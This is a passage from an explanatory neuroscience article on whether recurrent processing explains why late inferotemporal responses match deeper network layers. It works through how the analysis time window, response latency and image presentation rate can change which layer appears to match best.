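*Response dynamics in macaque ventral stream recapitulate the visual hierarchy* also favours a local-circuit explanation. Images that drove IT neurons best early in the response were simpler or had fewer parts than those that drove them best later, and the responses became sparser over time. This would be expected if neurons pool their inputs and inhibit their neighbours.

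Studies of people have produced similar results. *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics* finds that models of the human ventral stream need recurrent connections to follow its changing activity. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, the researchers used a second image to interrupt recurrent processing of the first. They found that recurrence shifts responses in the lateral occipital cortex, a human area that responds to objects, from mostly mid-level network features towards higher-level ones. Recurrence could therefore move the best match to a later layer without new input from the eye.

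Network scores are weaker evidence for recurrence. Running a recurrent layer three times is equivalent to stacking three layers with the same weights, so a deep feedforward network can imitate a shallow recurrent one. The advantage of the Inception networks and ResNets in the 2019 experiment suggests that late IT responses need more processing steps, but it does not show whether the brain performs those steps through recurrent connections.

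Recurrent networks do not always predict late responses better than feedforward networks. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) tested both kinds on IT responses to videos and found that they did about equally well. Feedforward predictions were much worse at about 480 to 570 milliseconds than at 90 to 180, and networks trained on video improved the late predictions only modestly. But these late responses come much later than those to the still images, and the video keeps changing in the meantime.

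Recurrence is therefore the better explanation for responses after about 150 milliseconds. Recurrence and separate feedforward signals may both contribute to the change between 74 and 120 milliseconds, but it is still unclear how much each contributes.

### How the time window could move the best layer

Suppose a neuron follows a feature from an early layer until 100 milliseconds after the image appears, and an unrelated feature from a late layer after that. Both features vary equally across images. If the neuron follows the early feature for a milliseconds of the window and the late one for b milliseconds, the early layer explains this share of the variance in its average response:

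share = (s × a)² / [(s × a)² + b²]

Here s is the strength of the early response relative to the late one. The late layer explains the rest.

| Window | Early layer's share, equal strengths | Early layer's share, early response twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 70–100 ms | 100% | 100% |
| 70–130 ms | 50% | 80% |
| 70–170 ms | 16% | 42% |
| 150–200 ms | 0% | 0% |

The same neuron matches the early layer in one time window and the late layer in another. In the usual window of 70 to 170 milliseconds, the late layer matches better in both columns, but only slightly better if the neuron begins with a strong burst. The shift would be less extreme in real neurons, because real features are correlated and responses change gradually, but recordings do show a shift in the same direction. In *Response dynamics in macaque ventral stream*, IT's correlation with early network layers rose sooner and faded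 faster than its correlation with deeper layers.

Human recordings show a similar order. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) compared an eight-layer network with magnetic signals from 15 people's brains. Deeper layers tended to reach their best match later, with a rank correlation of 0.35 between layer number and peak time. But these signals combine activity from many brain areas, so the order could come from activity spreading from one area to the next rather than from changes within one area.

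Averaging can also lower the score of a layer that has the right features throughout. If a neuron's rate rises by 3 spikes per second for each unit of a feature during the first 40 milliseconds of a window, and falls by 2 during the next 60, the average effect is (3 × 40 − 2 × 60) / 100 = 0, and a regression on the average would show no relation to the feature. The reversal Shi and colleagues found could have this effect in face patches, but only when the images are faces.

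Responses begin at different times in different parts of IT, and they begin later in AM than in ML. A fixed window of 70 to 170 milliseconds therefore captures more of the late phase from an array in a part that responds early than from one in a part that responds late. Some of the apparent differences in which layer best matches each part of IT could be due to this timing.

Presentation rate also matters. In the recordings from Kriegeskorte and colleagues, on which fc6 and fc7 tied, a new image appeared every 105 milliseconds. IT would have begun to respond to each new image about 175 milliseconds after the previous one appeared, so roughly the last quarter of the window mixes responses to two images. The new image may also have cut short the late processing of the previous one, as the scrambled picture did in the 2019 experiment.

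The evidence for a shift over time mostly compares early layers with late ones, so it does not show whether fc6 and fc7 would still match IT equally well in a different time window. Testing that would require fitting each late layer separately in each window, with the same images and neurons, and correcting each window for its own noise, since a short window contains fewer spikes.
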